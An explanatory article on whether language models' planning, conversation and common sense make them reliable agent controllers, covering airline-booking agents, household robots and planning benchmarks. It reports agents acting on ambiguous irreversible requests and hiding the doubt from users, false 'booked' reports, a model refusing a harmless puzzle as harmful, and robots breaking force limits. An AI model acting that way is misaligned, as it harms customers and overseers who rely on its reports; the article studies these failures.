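# Whether language models' planning, conversation and common sense make them reliable agent controllers

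## What it means for a language model to control an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes something, chooses an action and carries it out in pursuit of a goal. The agent's controller is the component that chooses the next action. For a long time, engineers built controllers from fixed rules or trained them for one narrow task. Since about 2022, they have increasingly used language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text to continue a given text. People now use these agents in software, customer service, robotics and medicine.

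Three abilities made language models candidates for controlling agents. They can break a goal into ordered steps that the agent can carry out, which researchers call task decomposition. They can hold a conversation, so people can state goals in ordinary words. They have also picked up a good deal of common sense, the everyday knowledge that people assume without stating it, such as that someone has to open the fridge before taking out the milk. It is still disputed whether these abilities are enough when the actions matter.

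A language model by itself only produces text. It runs in a loop inside ordinary software called a scaffold, or "harness" to many engineers, which also supplies its tools and memory. A test score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains. The scaffold also limits what the agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps. An agent that may search every file on a computer in any order but change none of them has considerable autonomy and a small action-space.

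### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An airline's chat agent can run on the same cycle. Suppose a customer is booked to fly to Denver on Wednesday evening and home on Thursday evening, and writes, "My Denver meeting has moved from Thursday to Friday. Please change my flight."

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the airline's standing instructions, a list of tools (search bookings, search flights, change a booking) and the customer's message. This is the model's first observation.
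2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the customer or a request to use a tool. Here it returns a request to search the bookings under the customer's name.
3. The scaffold runs the search and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer prompt. This time the model requests a list of flights to Denver on Thursday evening, and the scaffold runs that search too.
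5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool request, perhaps an offer of new flights for $60 more and a question whether to go ahead. That message ends the turn, and control passes back to the customer.

If the customer agrees, the model requests the change in a new turn. Codex sends the whole history with every call to the model, so the prompt keeps growing. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In the usual notation, the controller at step $t$ receives a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of the observations and actions so far, and picks the next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. The model has only $c_t$ and what it learned in training to base that choice on.

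Task decomposition starts when the model reads the message. The customer named one outcome, and the model has to break it into steps, such as finding the booking, checking the fare rules, searching for seats, pricing the change and making it, in an order that works. The model needs common sense to fill in what the customer left out. The message did not mention the flight home, but a return on Thursday evening now leaves before the meeting, so it has to move as well. The model uses conversation to tell the customer the price and get their consent. None of this helps without grounding, which means tying the model's words to what is true and possible in the agent's surroundings. The booking has to exist and be the right one, and the new flight has to have a free seat.

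*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 older models on 16 tasks in which a request for an irreversible action was ambiguous, such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations fit the name. When the search displayed one record but reported a total of two, 23 of the 36 models went ahead in more than half of their runs. When the search listed both records, only 6 did. Most of the models could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, so they had the information but did not act on it. Adding a line to the prompt that restricted the agent to what the user's words authorized cut the share of runs with an action from 54% to 9%, but it also made agents hold back when there was only one record.

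Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, opened the second record every time and never acted on the ambiguous request. When the search returned only the first match and gave no hint of another, they acted in 93 to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that when every permitted lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, any controller is equally likely to act in both situations before it asks its first question. It must either ask every customer for clarification or act without asking and risk choosing the wrong record. Solving this problem therefore requires a better search tool rather than a better model.

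### How language models came into the role

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, one worked example of a household chore and then the name of another, such as "make breakfast", without training it for the job (hence "zero-shot"). Human judges accepted 78% of the largest model's plans as correct, against 70% of plans written by people, though a restrictive graphical interface had made the human plans look worse. A simulated household could execute only 8% of the model's plans. Some steps named actions or objects that the simulator did not have, and others were ambiguous, like "open TV" for switching it on. Replacing each step with the nearest of 47,522 permitted ones raised the executable share to 73%, but the judges then accepted only 66% of the plans. GPT-3 could break a task into steps, but it received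 no observations at any point, so it was not yet controlling an agent.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts the model in a loop with its surroundings. It expands the model's possible outputs from the available actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is all of language. A "thought" from $\mathcal{L}$ adds a line to the context without changing anything outside the agent. The line might list subgoals or note that desk lamps are usually on desks, and later actions can draw on it. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Google's PaLM model completed 71% of games with thoughts and 45% without them, using the best prompt for each method. In a simulated online shop, the figures were 40% and 30%, while expert human shoppers reached about 60%. Yao and colleagues noted that the models could not make real purchases, which kept the experiments safe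 but also meant that wrong purchases lost no money.

It is less clear why the method worked. Experiments in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the success on tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the task and the worked examples in the prompt, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Swapping in synonyms was enough to upset the results. This is a serious objection to treating the 71% as evidence of planning, but a much weaker one to the loop, which people kept using with models that need far fewer examples. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) find that most agents are still built on the loop.

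### Wrong answers, wrong actions and what can be undone

A customer can check a wrong departure time given by a chatbot, but an agent that moves the wrong person's flight has changed the airline's database, possibly before anyone reads its output. Albayaydh and colleagues separate errors in text from errors in action, since an action can be well formed and still be the wrong thing to do. One common cause is a missing detail, such as a booking reference, which a person would ask for but models have tended to make up. The agent's report can also be false. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, so a tester has to look there and not at the transcript.

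Wrong answers lead to wrong actions when later steps build on them. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders stock based on it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper, splits an agent's state into its context and the changes it has made to the world. A developer can always delete a mistaken passage from the context, but whether a change to the world can be reversed depends on the action.

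What does it take to undo an action completely? Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- the agent, or the person it acts for, can restore that state without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Deleting a public message does not meet the last condition, because people have already read it. Reversing the flight change may not meet it either, because another passenger may buy the Wednesday seat once the agent gives it up, and restoring a database backup won't get the seat back. Restoring a saved copy can also cause new damage, such as erasing a colleague's later edits to the same file.

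Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects can't be undone. Of the 536 tools in their draft catalogue, 333 fall in the first class, and more than half of the other 203 (115) fall in the last. The labels are rough. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only about half stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a more severe class.

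In actual use, few agent actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. A Claude model made these classifications. About half the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. The 0.8% average is also a poor guide to agents at an airline or a bank, where a much larger share of the work may be hard to reverse.

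Dayos, a firm whose system IMDA presents as a case study, decides how much autonomy to give its agent by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30% and waits for an engineer to approve them. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

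The ability to undo an action is of little use if nobody learns that the action may need undoing. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the older models a tool for restoring what they had changed, and models that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. Standard tests would not have caught this. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), two well-known tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could have traced and reversed a wrong one.

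### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do in at least some attempts, and reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system does what it is capable of. An agent that rebooks a flight correctly once has shown that it is capable of the task, but the airline also needs to know how well it will handle the next ten thousand rebookings.

An agent can be very likely to succeed at least once in several attempts but much less likely to succeed every time. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of independent attempts at a task. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%, while its chance of three successes in a row is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. Testers use pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ separate attempts at the same task. Anthropic recommends this measure for agents that deal with customers.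 The 98% figure matters to a programmer who can run the agent three times and keep the best result, but a customer with one booking gets only one try.

The success rate, the average share of attempts that reach the goal, also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. One agent might fail at random on a quarter of all rebookings, while another fails only on bookings with an infant, which make up a quarter of the total. Both score 75%. The airline can send the infant bookings to its staff and let the second agent handle the rest, but it can't tell in advance which bookings the first agent will get wrong. This is why Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as independent of capability, since a less capable system can be dependable within its range and a very capable one can be erratic. Across 15 models, they found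 that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study, that an agent might become so accurate that it no longer matters how its rare failures happen. They say that high-stakes unsupervised work requires 99.9 to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. The duplicate-booking tests offer some evidence against this doubt. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it acted on fewer than 5% of the ambiguous requests and nearly all of the clear ones, without any work aimed specifically at reliability.

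Researchers and developers draw three conclusions from such evidence. Some hold that a language model can propose plans and actions, but that a verifier, a program separate from the model, must check them before the agent acts. Others expect models to become more reliable as they become more capable, so that most of today's failures disappear. A third group, including Rabanser and colleagues, argues that developers must measure and improve reliability separately, however capable models become.

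## Household robots: language models that break instructions into steps

Most of GPT-3's household plans failed in simulation because they named actions or objects that the simulated home did not have. A physical robot may also be unable to perform an action it can normally perform, because the object is in another room or the robot's hand is already full. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) tackled both problems with SayCan, which used Google's PaLM to control a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen.

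If someone tells a robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't work it. It may propose a trip to a nearby shop when asked how a robot would fetch an apple. Both answers make sense as text, but the model has no information about the particular robot or room.

### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

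SayCan does not let the model write its own steps. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple", which engineers trained beforehand. Each skill $\pi$ has a short description $\ell_\pi$, and before every step the system computes two numbers for each skill:

- $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$ is the probability that PaLM gives to the description as the next step, given the instruction $i$ and the steps already taken.
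- $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$ is the estimated probability that the robot would complete the skill if it started now, in state $s$. This estimate comes from a separate network that learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for completing the skill and 0 for failing. With those rewards, the expected reward is the same as the chance of success.

The robot then carries out the skill with the highest product:

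$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\, p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing to the task. The system adds the chosen skill to the text and scores the whole list again, repeating both steps until "done" gets the highest score.

In an example with made-up numbers, the robot is at the table and the sponge is on a counter across the room. PaLM gives 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge", so the language model alone would have the robot try to grasp a sponge that is out of reach. With no sponge in view, the success estimate is 0.05 for picking it up and 0.9 for finding it. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge. Once it reaches the counter, the success estimate for picking up the sponge rises to 0.8. PaLM now gives that step 0.7 because the list of steps already includes finding the sponge.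 The product, 0.56, is now the highest, so the robot picks up the sponge.

Ahn and colleagues tried the system on 101 instructions. Three people judged, by majority vote, whether the chosen skills would fulfil each instruction and, separately, whether the robot fulfilled it. In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In the real kitchen, correct plans fell 3 points to 81% and completed tasks fell 14 points to 60%. The gap between planning and execution was even wider when the researchers added skills for using drawers. The robot planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them.

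Without the success estimates, only 67% of plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The estimates helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as "put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already be holding the can, where they raised the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%. Ahn and colleagues traced 65% of the remaining errors to the language model, which often stopped early, such as after bringing one of two objects. When they replaced PaLM with a weaker model, FLAN, and kept the same skills, completed tasks fell from 74% to 61%. This was early support for the view that better language models make agents more reliable.

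SayCan always acts on the option with the highest product, even when the runner-up's is nearly as high. It cannot ask which one the person meant.

### Asking when several steps remain plausible

Suppose a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot can lift either, so estimating its chance of success doesn't help it choose, and the metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called KnowNo for such cases. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system uses the probability the model gives each letter as its confidence in that option.

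Those confidences may be badly off. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidences into a dependable rule for when to ask:

1. **Calibration set.** The researchers collect $N = 400$ example situations and label the correct option in each. For situation $i$, they compute $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f_i$, where $\hat f_i$ is the model's confidence in the correct option. A high $\kappa_i$ means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
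2. **Threshold.** They choose a tolerable failure rate $\epsilon$, say 0.15, and sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, here the 341st. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. **Prediction set.** In a new situation, the system keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least $1 - \hat q$, here 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and everything else drops out.
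4. **Act or ask.** If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the correct option with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ if the new situation comes from the same source as the calibration situations. Under that condition, the new situation's score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st calibration score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in that case the correct option meets the threshold for inclusion.

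Nothing in this argument requires the model's confidences to be accurate. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for, and the system still met its target with it. The price was more questions: the robot needed help in 86% of cases, against 67% with Google's PaLM 2. (The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn. They tighten the threshold a little so that, with 99% probability, it also holds for the set they have.)

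A robot that chose correctly 85% of the time at each step would complete only 44% of five-step tasks, if its errors were independent. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration task by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. A threshold set on those scores covers the whole sequence.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It planned correctly in 76% of trials and finished the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% when it could not ask for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee of meeting the target does not cover dropped objects. It assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step, that the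 text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person answers correctly.

The 85% guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a company calibrates a robot in its office kitchen and sells it to a family with a toddler, the guarantee no longer holds. Even where the assumption holds, 85% is an average across all requests. If one request in ten is dangerous, the robot could get every dangerous one wrong and still meet the target.

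The company could set a stricter target, but to reach the 99.9% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call for in unsupervised high-stakes work, the rule needs at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, it keeps every option and the robot asks for help every time. Labelling that many cases is practical, since Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step cases in an hour and a half. The robot's questions are likely to be the larger drawback. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the value of asking for help should be weighed against response time and the burden on people.

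### Telling bad plans from bad movements

Many newer robots replace SayCan's list of skills with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a short instruction directly into movements. A language model plans the task, gives the VLA its instructions and decides when each step is finished. When such a robot fails to clear a table, either model may have caused the failure.

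Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) sorts the failures by cause. The researchers gave two-armed robots eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase or sorting trash with the help of a web search. They kept the vision-language-action model (VLA) the same and compared two planners, the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which specialises in reasoning about physical scenes.

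| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

With the better planner, planning and movement caused equal shares of the failures. Movement failures also fell, although the VLA had not changed. Perhaps clearer instructions are easier to carry out, in which case the two causes of failure are not fully separate.

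In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing company Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arm. Ready-made software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, so the language model only had to choose commands such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message. Six models attempted six tasks based on the request to "pass the butter", five times each. Three people who did not know the tasks or the layout in advance steered the same robot with the same tools.

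| Task | Average of six models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while humans averaged 95%. The robot had no arm, so these failures come from the language model, but few of them involved putting steps in the wrong order. On the way to the kitchen, models picked points on a straight line to the target and ignored the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five runs, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck because the robot drifted around a corner after repeated failed moves. In the package task, the same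 model tentatively identified the right bag, turned the robot for a better view, lost track of which way it was facing and gave up.

The waiting task is weaker evidence, since even the humans failed a third of the time. The standing instructions also told the models that everyone was busy and that they should ask only necessary questions. Grok 4 announced a delivery and headed back to its charger six seconds later. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, under the same instructions, asked so many questions that it failed three of its five full deliveries. KnowNo's threshold lets a developer set how readily a robot asks questions, whereas in this test that depended on the model.

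Sharrock and colleagues also conclude that training a model for physical reasoning did not help, because Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 27% and the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%. The difference is four runs out of 30. In Google's comparison the robotics model did better, but that comparison used the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash and different tasks. The two results could both be right if the training improves how a model handles objects but not how it deals with people, though 30 runs per model are too few to tell.

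### Newer models and where they lose their way

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested 12 newer and older models on several robot bodies, mostly in simulation. The results depended heavily on how much of the movement the language model had to control. When models steered a robot arm themselves, one small motion at a time, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Every model did far better when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed the motions.

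On eleven navigation tasks, the models directed a four-legged robot while a ready-made controller handled its walking. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. Berman and colleagues then gave the models extra information to find out what limited their performance. Colour-coded depth maps made little difference, but a compass reading, a single number, improved the performance of every model they tried it on. For the robot arm, a cursor that reported the distance to whatever it pointed at raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The models could often identify the objects in front of the robot but not its position relative to them.

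One navigation task tests planning without perception by giving the model a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera, so it must write out all the movement commands in advance. Most models struggled at first, and Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a harder course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. Better sensors alone would not fix everything, because the models also had trouble turning a map into a route.

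Berman and colleagues ran some of the tests on a real robot dog. In an informal trial, every model failed to guide it once around the office hallways, mostly because the model missed a turn or wrongly treated the turn as already made. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging towards a glass door that reflected the table it was looking for, and the researchers had to stop it.

These results partly support the view that reliability improves with capability. Newer models did better overall, but not on every task. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the score for correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, while the score for getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. More reasoning had fixed most of one model's duplicate-booking errors, but it made little difference here for most models. The main exception in navigation was Mythos Preview, whose scores varied by nearly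 14 points depending on the reasoning setting.

SayCan's problem of judging what the robot can do right now also returned in a new form. When a language model could accept, edit or replace each motion proposed by a vision-language-action model (VLA), the pair did worse on familiar tasks than the VLA alone. One language model, Mythos Preview, too often overruled the VLA when leaving it alone would have worked. The strongest language models did help on three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all. Without a good estimate of when its VLA will succeed, a planner can't tell whether to intervene.

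Robots still perform some movements much less reliably than others. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid's whole body, and its planner handles tasks that last several minutes. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the company reported success rates of 68.4% for picking things up from a table and 45.7% from the floor. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. When it fails, a planner can only have it try again or ask a person to do the task. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor that Google DeepMind describes as more dexterous and reliable.

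### Physical common sense

For a robot, common sense has to cover the physical world, including the robot's own body. During early trials of Butter-Bench, a model tried to drive the robot down a flight of stairs. After Sharrock and colleagues added to the prompt that the robot had wheels, it began avoiding stairs. But models often could not tell stairs from ramps in the camera image. One drove closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the distance and went over the edge. The added sentence supplied missing common sense but did not improve the models' vision or driving. A developer also can't write down every such fact for a more complicated robot.

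Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure this kind of knowledge, partly with scenarios based on real injury reports. In one, a small boy has put a pill from his grandmother's organiser in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk. Other questions specify a robot's limits, such as how much force it may use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all broke such limits at least 30% of the time when they also had to reason about physics and images. Those are 2025 models, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the new planner follows safety constraints better than any earlier Google DeepMind robotics model.

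The same announcement introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner can predict that a task is impossible, refuse an unsafe action and ask for human help when it is uncertain. In SayCan, a separate trained estimate of success handled feasibility, and in KnowNo, a separate calibrated threshold determined when to ask for help. A single model that does all three is simpler to build and can use what it learned in training about things like pills and wet floors. But good scores on such a test don't provide a guarantee like KnowNo's, which itself holds only under certain conditions.

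*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that lower layers of the system should cap force and speed, trigger protective stops and enforce permissions, whatever the language model decides. These limits protect a person standing next to the robot from a hard blow, but they do not stop the robot from putting the metal bowl in the microwave, because it can do that slowly and with very little force.

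## Planning tests in which every plan can be checked

Ahn and colleagues needed three people to judge whether SayCan's plans would work, because nobody has written down all the rules of an office kitchen. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, study small artificial worlds whose rules are all written down. There, a program can check whether a plan works, so a language model gets no credit for a plan that only sounds sensible.

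### How a program checks a plan

A planning task has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $G$. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The function $\gamma(s, a)$ gives the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and is undefined if a precondition is false. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is valid if every step $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ is defined and the last state $s_T$ is in $G$.

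In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a robot arm that can hold one block at a time rearranges blocks on a table. It has four actions:

- **Pick up X** from the table, if nothing is on X and the arm is empty.
- **Put down X** on the table, if the arm is holding X.
- **Stack X on Y**, if the arm is holding X and nothing is on Y.
- **Unstack X from Y**, if X is on Y, nothing is on X and the arm is empty.

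Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps:

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, nothing on C, arm empty | Arm holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | Arm holds C | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on the table, nothing on B, arm empty | Arm holds B |
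| 4 | Stack B on C | Arm holds B, nothing on C | B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A on the table, nothing on A, arm empty | Arm holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Arm holds A, nothing on B | A on B, B on C |

A plan without step 2 still reads well: take C off A, pick up B, put B on C, and so on. The checking program rejects it at "pick up B" because the arm is still holding C. A plan that stops after step 4 meets every precondition but fails because it does not reach the goal.

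The two parts of the goal also interfere with each other. An agent that puts A on B first achieves half the goal, but it must then take A off again to move B, so it needs ten steps instead of six.

Researchers usually write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a program called VAL checks plans against them. Checking is quick because VAL goes through the plan only once, but finding a plan can be very slow. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Programs called classical planners search through these arrangements, using rules of thumb to estimate which are closer to the goal.

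### The argument that language models only retrieve plans

*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of such tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Its standard Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of them and Claude 3 Opus 59%.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that language models cannot plan by themselves. In their account, planning requires knowing what each action needs and does, and combining actions so that they don't interfere with each other. Language models have much of this knowledge. Someone who asks for a wedding plan receives that knowledge and may mistake it for a finished plan, because nobody runs a wedding plan through a validator. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly explained the early successes in household games by noting that the agent could mostly pursue one subgoal at a time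 and ignore interference.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue from computing time. An ordinary language model spends the same amount of computation on each token, or piece of text, however hard the question is. A hard planning problem needs a long search, so they argue that a model that answers it at the usual speed can't be searching. They call what it does instead approximate retrieval, which means producing something similar to plans in its training text.

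The best evidence came from Mystery Blocksworld, which has exactly the same structure as Blocksworld but replaces the names with misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The change doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the preconditions and effects. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus produced 356 correct plans in Blocksworld and none in Mystery Blocksworld. No ordinary language model reached 5% on the renamed version. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer at all, saying that doing so would be harmful.

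People also do worse on puzzles without familiar content, so a lower score alone would not prove that a model was retrieving plans from memory. But a fall from 59% to zero is much harder to explain if the model was working from the rules.

These scores are now out of date. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave the same 600 problems to a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which reasons at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of them, 52.8% of the Mystery version and 37.3% of a version with random strings for names. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the three standard sets, in about an eighth of a second each, while o1 took 40 seconds or more. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, found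 that nine models were similarly uneven. The best two solved 63.4% of problems from five domains. They did well at stacking blocks and running a lift, and poorly at mixing drinks and tidying a house.

### Letting the model propose and a program check

Kambhampati and colleagues did not conclude that language models are useless for planning. Their design, LLM-Modulo, pairs a model with a verifier in a loop:

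1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. It translates the plan into the form that the checking programs need.
3. The checking programs, called critics, test the plan. VAL might check the preconditions, while another program checks that a trip stays within budget.
4. If a critic objects, a controller sends the objection back to the model, for example "step 2 fails because the arm is not empty", and the model tries again.
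5. The loop ends when every critic that checks correctness accepts the plan, or when the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Any plan that leaves this loop is valid under the critics' rules, however poor the model is. A poor model only makes the loop less likely to produce a plan. The critics have to be separate programs because GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticised its own answers to a puzzle similar to map colouring, the results got worse because it rejected correct answers as well as wrong ones.

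With the verifier VAL as the critic, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% in the Mystery version. If its guesses were independent and right 35% of the time, roughly GPT-4's rate, it would solve $1 - 0.65^{15}$, or more than 99%, of the problems in 15 rounds without feedback. The actual 82% suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain problems, where more attempts and feedback did little to help the model produce a plan VAL could accept.

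### Language models against the competition winners

The strongest evidence against the retrieval argument comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the chance that the answers were in a model's training data. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans longer than 1,000 steps.

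Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory for each task.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

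Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152. The table gives the number solved out of 45 in each domain.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rebuild towers) | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, respecting allergies) | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 23 |
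| Floortile (paint a pattern on floor tiles) | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 45 |
| Rovers (collect samples and send data) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 31 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 30 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 33 |
| Total of 360 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 | 234 |

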